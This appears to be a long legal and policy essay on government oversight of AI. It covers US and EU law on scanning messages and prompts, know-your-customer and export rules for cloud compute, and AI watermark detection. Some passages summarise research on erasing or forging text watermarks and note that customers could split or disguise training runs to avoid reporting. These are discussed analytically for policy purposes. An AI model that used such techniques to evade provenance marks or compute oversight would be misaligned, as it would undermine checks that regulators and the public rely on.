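The doctrine began with *United States v. Place* (1983), in which drug agents at New York's LaGuardia airport took a traveller's suitcases and had a dog sniff them. The Court held that keeping the bags for 90 minutes was unreasonable, but that the sniff was not a search, because it "does not expose noncontraband items" that would otherwise stay hidden. In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), one state trooper wrote a speeding driver a warning while another walked a dog round the car, and the dog led them to marijuana in the boot. The Court upheld the sniff, reasoning that nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in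 possessing contraband.

Two other cases limit the doctrine. The Court distinguished the thermal imager in *Kyllo* from a drug dog because the imager could detect lawful activity inside a house, such as somebody taking a bath. In *Florida v. Jardines* (2013), police took a drug dog onto the porch of a Miami house, where it smelled marijuana growing inside. The Court held that this was a search even though the dog was as selective as the one in *Caballes*. The officers had gone onto private property to gather evidence, and visitors have no implied permission to do that.

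*Data Mining, Dog Sniffs, and the Fourth Amendment*, a 2014 student note in the *Harvard Law Review*, draws on these cases to argue that software could look for criminals in data about everyone without violating the Fourth Amendment if it met four conditions. The software would use only data that the government had obtained lawfully, it would recognise only illegal activity, no human would see anything private until the software had established probable cause, and false positives would be rare.

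The note uses a drug dog to answer the complaint that a scanner must process everything a person writes. The dog also smells perfume and dirty laundry but doesn't react to them, so the police learn nothing about them. If that is right, only what the software reports matters, even though it processes everything.

Matching photos against a list of known abuse images meets the second condition fairly well. Possessing those images is a crime for almost anybody, the check gives a yes-or-no answer, and a picture that isn't on the list produces no report. This holds only as long as the list is limited to such images, since a match with a banned leaflet would not reveal contraband. The note records that Justice David Souter's dissent in *Caballes* cited false-positive rates for dogs between 7% and 60%, so a threshold like Apple's would have compared very well.

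A classifier that judges the meaning of a prompt is much less like a drug-sniffing dog, partly because even a good classifier might raise thousands of false alarms for each real threat. But a perfect one would have the same legal problem. Cocaine is illegal to possess, whereas a question about how a nerve agent works is usually lawful to ask. The software would report lawful words because they suggest that a crime may follow. The Court has never applied the binary-search rule to anything like that, and *Kyllo* supports the opposite result.

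Even matching known images has trouble meeting the first condition when it happens on a user's device. The dogs in *Place* and *Caballes* smelled air that had already escaped from the luggage and the car, whereas a scanner on a phone operates inside the device. The note assumes that its software would search records people had already exposed to others, and would not intrude "into personal computers or the content of email". The government might reply that Apple's design checked only photos that users were about to upload, but that argument is less persuasive now that *Chatrie* has strengthened people's claim to what they store with a company.

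The note also came out four years before *Carpenter*. It was based on the assumption that the government could lawfully assemble phone, purchase and bank records about everyone, but courts have since narrowed that power. The four conditions remain a useful checklist, but fewer databases would now meet the first.

### Europe starts from a different question

In the United States, Apple could have gone ahead with scanning on users' devices in 2021 without raising a Fourth Amendment issue, provided the government had not pressured it to. In the European Union, a messaging company needs legal permission even to scan voluntarily, because the ePrivacy Directive protects the confidentiality of messages against companies as well as governments.

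A temporary regulation gave that permission from 2021. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 311 to 228 against extending it, according to the European Parliament's *Extension of the temporary derogation from the ePrivacy Directive* (2026). The regulation expired on 3 April, leaving companies without an EU exemption for nearly four months. Parliament then accepted a new version with amendments, and the CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents the member states, gave final approval on 23 July. The new rules last until 3 April 2028. Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and the social app Yubo scan voluntarily, according to Reuter's *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026).

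The rules in the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026) exclude messages to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" seem to exclude checks that a phone makes on a message just before encrypting it. According to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), France complained that the wording was very broad but voted for the rules so that reporting could resume. The rules also treat matching known material differently from judging new material. A person must confirm any newly detected image or suspected grooming before the company reports it. Software that scans text may look only for patterns pointing to possible abuse, and must not be able to "deduce the substance" of what people write.

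The permanent regulation is still under negotiation. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have let authorities order companies to scan private messages, including encrypted ones. The member states dropped compulsory scanning in November 2025 but wanted to keep voluntary scanning. Critics quoted in Digital Watch's *EU states strike deal on chat-scanning law* feared that companies would scan anyway to protect themselves from liability. Park gave a similar warning about the Cooper Davis Act.

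By June 2026 the negotiators had provisionally agreed that the regulation would not weaken encryption or require anyone to decrypt messages, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). They still disagreed about who could be scanned. At least nine countries want to let companies look for known images, new images and grooming in anyone's unencrypted messages. Parliament wants to allow searches only of specific users and only for known images. It also wants to require a judge's permission, Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*.

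Encryption then came back into dispute. Reuter reports that, according to a document leaked on 1 December, Ireland, then chairing the Council, proposed removing the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary scheme. The German bar association warned that this could allow scanning on devices. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026), by a campaigner and former member of the European Parliament. *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O’Keeffe, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images, told the Irish government that children were at risk without a quick agreement. Negotiators were due to finish on 8 December, although Reuter thought that far from certain. If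 they fail, the interim rules continue.

Courts would review any final law under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires a measure that limits privacy to have a basis in law, respect the "essence" of the right, and be necessary and proportionate to its aim. They would not begin by asking whether a search took place, a question American judges argue about at length. The interim rules already treat voluntary scanning as an interference with the privacy of every user.

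The EU's Court of Justice developed its approach in cases about data retention. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) it struck down a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for between six months and two years. The directive did not violate the essence of privacy, because companies did not keep the content of messages, but it was disproportionate because it covered people with no connection to any crime. In *Schrems* (2015) the Court added that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications compromises the essence of privacy. No public benefit can justify such a law, so judges do not weigh its benefits against the harm to privacy. American law has no equivalent, since courts always do this weighing, even under the special-needs doctrine.

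*La Quadrature du Net* (2020) is closer to AI monitoring. French law allowed the government to make telecom companies run software over their customers' traffic and location data to look for signs of terrorism. The Court of Justice permitted this only while the country faced a serious threat to national security that was genuine and either present or foreseeable, for a limited time and under review by a court or independent body. A person also had to recheck each positive result before the authorities acted on it. These conditions are stricter than those the appeals court imposed on New York's subway searches, which were permanent and needed no specific threat. But the French software did not read messages, and the Court of Justice still allowed a form of scanning without suspicion.

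The European Court of Human Rights, a separate court in Strasbourg, considered encryption in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024). Russian law required messaging services to store all messages for up to six months and to help the security service decrypt them. In 2017 the service demanded the means to read the messages of six Telegram users it suspected of terrorism. Telegram replied that it could not comply without weakening encryption for everybody. Anton Podchasov, another Telegram user, challenged the law. The court held that general access to the content of messages without adequate safeguards impairs "the very essence" of the right to private life, and that a duty to decrypt that weakens security for all users is disproportionate.

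Neither court has ruled on scanning on users' devices. A government would argue that a phone which reports only known images leaves the encryption intact and gives nobody general access to messages. That argument is respectable for a narrow system like Apple's, but it would be much weaker for software that reads every prompt on a laptop and reports the worrying ones. Such software would analyse the content of everyone's conversations and report people whom nobody had reason to suspect.

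## Know-your-customer rules for computing power

Governments can check who uses the computers that AI runs on, as well as what people do with AI. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, which many developers rent from cloud companies. In 2024 the US government proposed a know-your-customer rule for those companies' foreign customers but never finalised it. Since November 2026, however, an export rule has required some data centres to investigate who owns their customers.

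### The rule that Commerce never finished

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, published the proposal on 29 January 2024. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*, it covered American companies that rent out computing infrastructure, such as servers, and their foreign resellers. According to Blank Rome, another law firm, the proposal would require providers to run a written customer-identification programme and report foreigners who trained large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks. It would also let the department cut off particular foreigners or countries.

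The identification duty came from an executive order that President Trump signed in January 2021, which the Bureau of Industry and Security still lists among its legal authorities. The order calls for a foreign customer's name, address, payment source, email, phone number, the IP addresses used to access the account, and the time of each access. Only foreigners would have to prove their identity, but a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking every customer for some information.

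The proposed duty to report training runs depended on what a provider knew. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" included awareness that such a run was highly probable, which the government could infer from wilful blindness. The reporting duty came from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the proposal as unfinished that March, and no final version appears to have followed. The 2021 order is still in force, so the department could revive the identification duty without a new instruction from the president.

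The Bureau of Industry and Security has also put similar duties into export licences. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published in the Federal Register in January 2026, changed how the bureau reviews applications to export certain advanced chips. An applicant must show that the buyer checks its own customers rigorously enough to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The applicant must also list remote users who are in, or whose ultimate parent company is in, any of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

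### Renting a chip instead of buying it

For years the bureau held that selling computing power did not count as exporting a computer. The law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (Wiley, 2026) traces this position to a 2009 advisory opinion that the bureau reaffirmed in 2014. As a result, a Chinese company that could not get a licence to import an advanced American chip could still rent time on the same chip in another country.

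An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of that gap. A company now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Customers whose ultimate parent is headquartered there also count. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s.

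Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that the threshold applies to a single data centre or several networked to work as one. The rule also covers a centre that takes on such customers after receiving its chips. Centres that were already serving them have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

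According to the opening summary of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), data centres, foreign chip factories and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, which includes finding out whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls them, even indirectly. This is part of complying with the licence requirement, because an operator that doesn't know who owns its customers can't know whether it needs a licence. Morrison Foerster's list of the changes doesn't include an identification programme like the one proposed in 2024 or a duty to send the government a list of every customer.

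Some information does go to the government. The rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Shipments to companies headquartered in the US are exempt if monthly reports are filed, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Those reports concern hardware exports, which governments have long monitored through customs.

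The Bureau of Industry and Security says it aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing export restrictions (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). This purpose is very far from ordinary crime control, although breaking export rules is also a crime.

### Bills on remote access and on finding chips

A company that wanted to fight the November rule would probably challenge the bureau's authority before raising the Fourth Amendment. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, by 369 votes to 22 according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the bill went to the Senate banking committee. Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026) describes the bill as requiring foreign entities to get a licence to access controlled technology through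 a cloud network. A challenger could ask why Congress needed the bill if the bureau already had this power. The bureau could reasonably answer that its rule licenses the shipment of chips according to how the buyer will use them, which it has always done.

Someone challenging an export control rule would have fewer legal options than the charter boat owners in the Gulf of Mexico, who won under the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress exempted export controls from most of that Act, including its provisions on public comment and judicial review. A customer-identification rule based on the 2021 order would rest on emergency economic powers and would not have that exemption, though the government could still argue that the Act exempts foreign affairs from the comment requirement.

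Other lawmakers want to track the chips themselves. AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* reproduces a bill that would require the Commerce Department to set standards for "chip security mechanisms", mainly a way to verify where an exported chip is. One method measures how long the chip takes to respond to a signal from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,500 kilometres of the server.

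A House committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). The Senate's annual defence bill would probably include it, according to a July news report reproduced in *Tech* (2026), from the Office of Senator Banks. The chip bill does not appear to have become law.

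The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that this kind of check protects privacy and gives the government no means of surveillance. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that adding location checks to chips would create weaknesses that attackers could use. Both could be right, since they address different risks. The supporters have the stronger constitutional argument, because the location of a chip installed in a rack reveals almost nothing about anyone's life, unlike the location of a phone, and the buyers of exported chips are mostly foreign companies abroad. That argument would not extend to a mechanism that reported what the chip was computing.

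### What the bank cases decided

The model for all these duties is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which let the Treasury require banks to keep records and report some transactions. In the main precedent, *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld the record-keeping rules, so a rule requiring cloud companies only to know and record their customers' names looks fairly safe. The Court's treatment of reports to the government was more complicated.

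People also had to report their foreign bank accounts and any cash over $5,000 that they took into or out of the country. The Court upheld both requirements, citing Congress's broad power over foreign commerce and the government's long-accepted right to search people at the border.

Banks also had to report domestic cash transactions of more than $10,000. The Court rejected the banks' Fourth Amendment objection because the requirement was limited and reasonably related to a legitimate purpose, and because companies have a weaker claim to secrecy than people do. It did not decide whether the domestic reports violated customers' rights, because the depositors who sued had not alleged that they made a cash transaction that large and so could not bring the challenge.

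Justice Lewis Powell and Justice Blackmun, who joined his opinion, cast two of the six majority votes. Powell accepted the rules as the Treasury had written them but warned that the Act was open-ended enough to authorise much more. "Financial transactions can reveal much about a person's activities, associations, and beliefs," he wrote, adding that at some point reporting would intrude on legitimate expectations of privacy.

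Two years later Powell wrote the Court's opinion in *United States v. Miller*. Treasury agents investigating an untaxed whiskey distillery in Georgia had used grand jury subpoenas to get Mitch Miller's records from two banks, and the banks did not tell him. People usually cite the case for the rule that customers have no Fourth Amendment interest in bank records, but the opinion is narrower in one respect. In a footnote, Powell contrasted the agents' subpoenas, which were aimed at one man, with a wide-ranging inquiry into people's intimate affairs, citing his own warning in *Shultz*.

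The Supreme Court has never squarely approved a duty to report ordinary domestic customers in bulk, though lower courts and the Treasury have since assumed otherwise. A court would still be very unlikely to strike down the $10,000 rule, because the practice is so old and the third-party doctrine is so broad for bank records. A new and broader duty on another industry would not have fifty years of practice behind it.

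### Company owners and $200 transfers

Two disputes from 2025 tested reporting duties that were much broader than the 1970s rules.

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them. The Treasury expected it to cover about 32 million companies. Owners had to supply a name, date of birth, address and identity document, and people could be imprisoned for wilfully failing to report. In March 2024 a federal judge in Alabama ruled that Congress lacked the constitutional power to pass the Act. The Eleventh Circuit reversed in December 2025 in *National Small Business United v. U.S. Department of the Treasury*, holding that the Act was a valid regulation of commerce and did not violate the Fourth Amendment on its face.

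This ruling is the best recent support for a rule requiring cloud companies to report who owns their customers, since the information is much the same. But the court rejected only a challenge to the law as written, so a particular company could still object to how the law affected it. The Treasury had also exempted American companies from reporting in March 2025, before the ruling, so the judges were not reviewing a system that was collecting millions of domestic files. In addition, the state can reasonably ask who owns a company when it grants the privileges of incorporation, whereas renting a server does not require a charter.

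The other dispute began in March 2025, when the Treasury ordered businesses that transfer money or cash cheques in 30 postcodes near the Mexican border, in California and Texas, to report cash transactions of more than $200 instead of more than $10,000. The order was meant to expose drug cartels, but it would also have put somebody who sent $250 to a relative into a federal database. Businesses sued, arguing among other things that the order was an unreasonable search.

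Federal judges in Texas and California blocked the order that spring for the businesses that had sued. They relied mainly on the damage the paperwork would do to small firms and on flaws in how the Treasury had made the order. The rulings are therefore weak authority on the Fourth Amendment, and people who cite them as privacy victories overstate them. In September the Treasury issued a new order with a threshold of $1,000.

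The $200 order is close to what Powell was worried about. In 1974, $10,000 would have bought two or three new cars, so a reporting rule at that threshold touched few people's private lives. A $200 threshold reaches ordinary weekly spending. The same reasoning should apply to computing power, where a rule that starts at millions of dollars' worth of chip time would cover a very different group of people from one that starts at a single rented chip.

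### From the customer's name to the customer's data

A government could ask a computing company for four kinds of information about its customers. No court has ruled on a compute rule that requires any of them, so the conclusions below are predictions. They concern customers in the United States.

Identity is the easiest information for the government to require. Federal appeals courts have consistently held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the subscriber details they give an internet company, and *Carpenter* did not change that. A rule requiring providers to verify and keep customers' names would very probably survive, as hotels' duty to keep a guest register did in *Patel*. Requiring providers to send every name to an agency each month is riskier, mainly because of the providers' own rights. A judge blocked New York's demand for data on all of Airbnb's hosts, whereas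 the reporting rule upheld in *Shultz* covered only certain large bank transactions. A compute rule with a high reporting threshold would be comparable to the bank rule.

The 2021 order's demand for IP addresses and access times is the part of the identity level most open to legal challenge. An IP address can often show roughly where somebody was, so a log of every access over several years would begin to resemble a record of movements. Most courts have treated IP addresses as unprotected, and a company's logins tend to come from the same office. But a lawyer challenging the rule would still attack this part first, because *Chatrie* was about location.

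**The amount of compute used** looks like the amount on a cheque, because the provider already has the figure for billing. The closest cautionary case is *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018), about meters that recorded a household's electricity use every 15 minutes. The Seventh Circuit held that collecting the data was a search, because the pattern showed when people were at home and what they were doing. It found the search reasonable because the city was running a utility and not looking for criminals, but added that its answer might change if the city took readings more often or shared them freely with the police.

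A company's monthly total of computing power used is harmless compared with a home's electricity meter readings. A minute-by-minute record of one person's rented chip is closer to those readings, but it still shows much less, since a chip that is busy at 3 a.m. may be running while its user sleeps. Courts would probably uphold a rule requiring reports of totals above a threshold.

A regulator most wants to know the **type of workload** a customer is running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) argues that a provider can often tell whether a customer is training a large model or running an existing one without seeing any code or data. Training a large model usually keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and sends heavy traffic between them, whereas answering users' questions produces a different pattern. The paper contends that providers already have most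 of this information. A customer could still try to hide a training run by disguising its pattern.

A report of this kind goes one step beyond *Miller*, because the bank only handed over records it had, while the cloud company would be analysing its customers for the government. The analysis would be state action if a law required it, but whether it would also be a search is a harder question. In *Carpenter* the Court considered what police could infer from records as well as what the records contained. But the inference that a company is training a large model is about a business. The firm may guard that fact as a trade secret, but it has little to do with the privacies of life that *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* protect. The government would probably win, particularly if the provider could contest the demand before any penalty.

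The knowledge standard could cause more trouble than the reporting requirement. If wilful blindness counts as knowledge, a cautious provider may start looking inside its customers' machines to avoid liability. Critics of the Cooper Davis Act feared that messaging companies would do the same.

The government's advantage disappears for **content**. The code, training data and model weights on a rented server, and the prompts that users send to a model running there, are the customer's own files, much like the stored documents that the Court mentioned in *Chatrie*. A rule that made providers inspect them and report to an agency would face the same difficulties as a law that made chatbot companies scan every conversation, and would have to be justified under the special-needs doctrine. Providers increasingly offer "confidential computing", which keeps data encrypted even while a chip is working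 on it, so some could not comply without redesigning their service.

*Chatrie* would therefore matter very little for names, billing totals and company ownership. It would start to matter for detailed logs of when and where a particular person connected, and it would probably decide a case about content.

The Stored Communications Act creates a separate problem at the lower levels, because it protects names and payment details, though less strongly than content. An agency rule based only on an executive order would have trouble overriding a statute, so a duty to report American customers would in practice need an act of Congress.

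### Customers abroad

The 2024 proposal and the November rule both target foreigners, which greatly helps the government. Under *Verdugo-Urquidez*, a foreign company or person outside the United States with no substantial connection to it has no Fourth Amendment rights to assert. In *Shultz*, the Court also gave Congress more room to regulate transactions that cross the border than domestic ones. A duty on American cloud companies to identify foreign customers, and even to report their large training runs, would very probably survive, since the provider would be the only party in court and would be arguing about its own records.

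An operator in Malaysia that must investigate a customer's owners to keep its supply of American chips is in an even weaker position. It is a foreign company outside the United States, and it could avoid the duty by buying other chips, although there may be few suitable for the most advanced work.

A Chinese company's subsidiary with staff and an office in California can invoke the Fourth Amendment, as can a foreign student in the country. A customer's nationality or the location of its parent company's headquarters therefore doesn't establish that it has no constitutional rights. This matters more for a rule on American cloud companies than for the November rule, which is about data centres overseas. Any foreign-customer rule would also burden Americans, since they would have to show that they are American. Banks have asked all new customers for identification since 2003 under a similar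 rule, without much constitutional trouble.

### Would knowing the customer help?

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that cloud companies check customers above a certain amount of compute, keep records and report high-risk customers. They argued that a ban on selling chips is permanent and crude, whereas a cloud company can limit a customer's computing power and cut it off at any time. The scheme would also give governments early warning if an unknown developer started training a very large model.

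They proposed a "dynamic" threshold, meaning one that the government would revise with industry so that it caught developers at the frontier and left the rest alone. Biden's 2023 order supplies a useful figure, since it told developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a rented H100 achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, which is an assumption, the training run would need

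10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3,600) ≈ 69 million chip-hours,

and at an assumed $2 an hour it would cost about $140 million.

Most of the privacy objection doesn't apply to a threshold that high, because individuals don't spend $140 million on personal projects, and the few customers who do spend it are companies used to answering regulators' questions. The objection is much stronger if officials lower the threshold to catch smaller dangers, and they are under constant pressure to do so. Renting the November rule's 760 chips would cost about $13 million a year at the same price, and the chips would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is low for a rule about frontier training, but reasonable for a rule meant to deny computing power to a rival.

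Critics who doubt the scheme's usefulness point out that fixed thresholds become outdated. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take an eighth as many in two years and fall below a threshold set at today's level. Inflation has had the opposite effect on the $10,000 threshold for money, which the Treasury has never raised to match it, so the rule now covers transactions worth far less than Congress had in mind. Letting officials revise the compute threshold would keep it current but slightly weaken the constitutional case for the scheme, since Powell worried that the Treasury could extend its rules without asking anyone.

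A customer could also split a training run among several providers, so that each saw only a modest job. Bank customers split cash deposits in the same way to avoid reporting rules, which Congress made a crime in 1986. Training runs are harder to split because the parts have to exchange data constantly, but the techniques are improving. A shared registry would reveal split runs, though it would also give one body a list of everybody's computing. The largest developers own or control much of their computing capacity, and the government already knows who they are.

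The bank system suggests another problem, that agencies collect more than they read. The Government Accountability Office found in 2024 that law enforcement agencies had accessed only about 5% of the cash reports that banks had filed over the previous decade. Defenders can fairly reply that nobody knows in advance which report will matter and that the duty to report deters some wrongdoing, but these points can't be the whole argument because they would justify almost any amount of collection.

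Egan and Heim conceded that their scheme would not deal with every risk from AI. It is best suited to finding an unknown developer or a sanctioned company behind a shell company. It would do almost nothing about somebody like the Tumbler Ridge shooter, who used an ordinary chatbot account, or a person who runs a downloaded model on one computer at home, because neither would use nearly enough computing power to reach the threshold.

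## Checking AI output for watermarks

Governments can also check whether an AI system made a finished picture or text. California and the European Union now require AI companies to mark their output so that software can identify it as AI-made. Marking is the mildest of the four kinds of oversight.

### Two ways to mark content

A company can attach provenance data to a file, recording which system made it and when. The company signs this record cryptographically so that software can tell if anyone has altered it. The signature is very hard to forge, but taking a screenshot of a picture is enough to lose the record.

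A company can also put a statistical mark into the content itself. In an image, the mark is a set of pixel changes too small for people to notice, and it may survive a screenshot. In text, the mark has to lie in the choice of words.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a method that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, software uses the previous token and a secret key to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and nudges the model towards the green one. The lists change at every step, so a reader sees nothing odd. A stronger nudge makes the mark harder to remove but the writing worse. *WaterJudge* (2024), a study of the trade-off between text quality and detection, explains that the detector needs only the software that splits text into tokens and the function that produces the lists, not the model itself.

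### How often the detector is wrong

Somebody who writes without the lists will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. The detector counts them and measures how far the count lies above chance:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here T is the number of tokens, G is the number of green ones and γ is the share expected by chance. Take a text of 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, with γ = 0.5. Chance predicts 100 green tokens. If the detector finds 130, then

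z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.2.

An unmarked text would reach this cut-off about once in 100,000 times, so a detector would wrongly flag about 10,000 of a billion unmarked texts. The cut-off is realistic, since *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks* (2025) uses a threshold of 4.

The estimate is slightly too low because it relies on a bell curve. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) uses the binomial distribution, which gives exact odds and, in this example, about 13,000 false flags. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that the z-score produces more false positives in practice than its formula predicts.

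When 65% of the tokens are green, as they are here, a text of T tokens has a z-score of 0.3 × √T. A 50-token message therefore scores only 2.1. About one unmarked message in 60 would score at least that high, which is a serious problem for anyone checking text messages.

On longer texts, a watermark detector is far more reliable than a scanner looking for planned attacks, mainly because AI writing is common and planned attacks are rare. Suppose 10% of one billion long texts carry a watermark (an invented share) and the detector catches 90% of those. It would flag 90 million texts correctly and about 9,000 wrongly. But a correct flag shows only that somebody used AI, which is usually legal.

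### Erasing a mark and faking one

The error rates above assume that nobody is trying to fool the detector. Carmona, Irureta and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Design, Pick the Attack*, studied an attacker who reads a watermark's published design and then chooses to either erase the mark by rewording the text or copy it onto text the model never wrote. Every existing watermark they compared failed. Their own proposal held up better, but rewording still removed about half of its signal.

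*Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which rewording software evaded every watermark tested, with almost no loss of quality and without access to the detector. It also cites a 2024 result in which access to a detector that scored individual sentences helped attackers copy the watermark. Wider public access to a detector may therefore make forgery easier.

Watermarks can also spread without an attacker. In *Watermarking LLM-Generated Datasets in Downstream Tasks*, a second model trained on watermarked text produced text with a detection score of about 6. This was lower than the original text's score of about 20 but still above the detection threshold, so a watermark doesn't prove which model wrote a passage.

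Removing a watermark lets some AI content go unnoticed, whereas forging one can falsely link a text to a company or make a genuine photograph look AI-generated. A court should worry more about forged watermarks, at least if anyone plans to use a watermark as evidence.

### What California and the EU require

California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024 and amended it with AB 853 in 2025. The Act's main duties took effect on 2 August 2026, and the state amended it twice more on 30 September. One of those amendments, SB 1000, took effect immediately and removed the threshold of a million monthly users, so the Act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California (Morrison Foerster, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements*, 2026).

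According to the bill text on CalMatters (2026), companies must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems make, as far as technically feasible. The requirement does not cover text. The disclosure must give the company's name, the system and its version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the system created or altered the content. Companies must also offer a free public tool that reads the disclosures. The tool may not show personal information unless the person has expressly agreed. Companies can be penalized $5,000 for each day of violation.

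SB 1000 renamed the "AI detection tool" a "disclosure verification tool", which is more accurate. A company's tool only has to recognise that company's marks, so finding no mark doesn't show that a human made the picture.

Large platforms have duties from 1 January 2027. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), they must detect provenance data in the content they distribute and show users whether that data identifies the content as AI-made. They must not knowingly remove it. These duties apply only to data that follows widely adopted standards. TechInformed notes that websites hosting AI models for download also have duties from the same day, and that makers of cameras and other recording devices have duties from 2028.

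Article 50 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect, because it covers text. Since 2 August 2026, providers of systems launched from that date have had to mark AI output in a machine-readable way. Older systems had until 2 December. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, that extension was the only change the Digital Omnibus made to Article 50. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic set out in August how it would mark Claude's text.

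The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out how companies can comply. It generally calls for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark because, as the law firm Slaughter and May notes, no single technique is enough. According to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, companies that sign the code must make detection free, and must connect their detectors by 2 February 2027 so that nobody has to try each company's tool in turn. The code also encourages them to keep privacy-sensitive information out of the metadata.

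### A public tool and labels on public posts

No US court appears to have ruled on a watermark check under the Fourth Amendment, so what follows is prediction.

Using a public detection tool is probably not a search. The law requires the company to build the tool, but the person who uploads a picture chooses to have it checked. If a friend sent the picture privately, the friend took the risk that the recipient would share it. A police officer who runs the tool on a public post learns about something the poster made public.

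An officer might also run the tool on a file that police already hold lawfully. The closest precedent is another holding in *Jacobsen*, the case about the damaged FedEx package. The agents also ran a chemical test on the powder without a warrant, and the Court held that this was not a search because the test could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine. That reasoning helps the officer less here because AI content isn't contraband. But a court would probably still see little harm in checking a single file that police could already view.

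Platforms that read marks on public posts are in much the same position. From January, California law will require them to do it, so a court could well treat the reading as the government's, as the Supreme Court did with the railway tests in *Skinner*. Even so, the content is public. A poster could object that nobody knowingly exposes a mark they can't see. A court would probably reject that argument under *California v. Greenwood* (1988), which held that police may search rubbish left at the kerb in opaque bags because anyone else could have opened them. Anyone can likewise download a public picture and read its metadata.

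The California Act's coverage of messaging services is harder to classify. Its definition of a large online platform includes a "mass messaging platform", meaning a direct messaging service that lets users send content to more than 100 people at once. A group of 150 relatives and neighbours may think of its chat as private. The words "public-facing" in the definition may or may not apply to messaging services. If they don't, the state has ordered companies to check some private messages for marks. A court would probably uphold that requirement, because the label goes only to people who already have the picture and no official learns anything. It would view the requirement very differently if a later amendment made companies send the results to an agency.

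### Scanning private messages for marks

If Congress required messaging companies to check every private message for an AI watermark and report matches to an agency, perhaps to trace disinformation, the companies would be acting for the government. The messages would be content, which has the strongest protection after *Chatrie*. The government would have to argue that the check is a binary search, like a drug dog's sniff.

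A watermark detector resembles a drug-sniffing dog in some ways. A simple detector gives a yes-or-no answer that doesn't depend on what the message is about. On a long text, its false-alarm rate is far below the rates Justice Souter cited for dogs.

But using AI is usually lawful, unlike possessing cocaine, and people can have good reasons to hide it. They may have used it to help write a condolence letter, a resignation or a message to an estranged brother. A detector that reports this use reveals lawful private activity, as the thermal imager in *Kyllo* did. California's disclosure also gives more than a yes-or-no answer, since it includes a time, a date and an identifier. The analogy to cocaine would work only for a mark that appeared on nothing but illegal material, and a company would be unlikely to mark the output of a system it knew made only such material.

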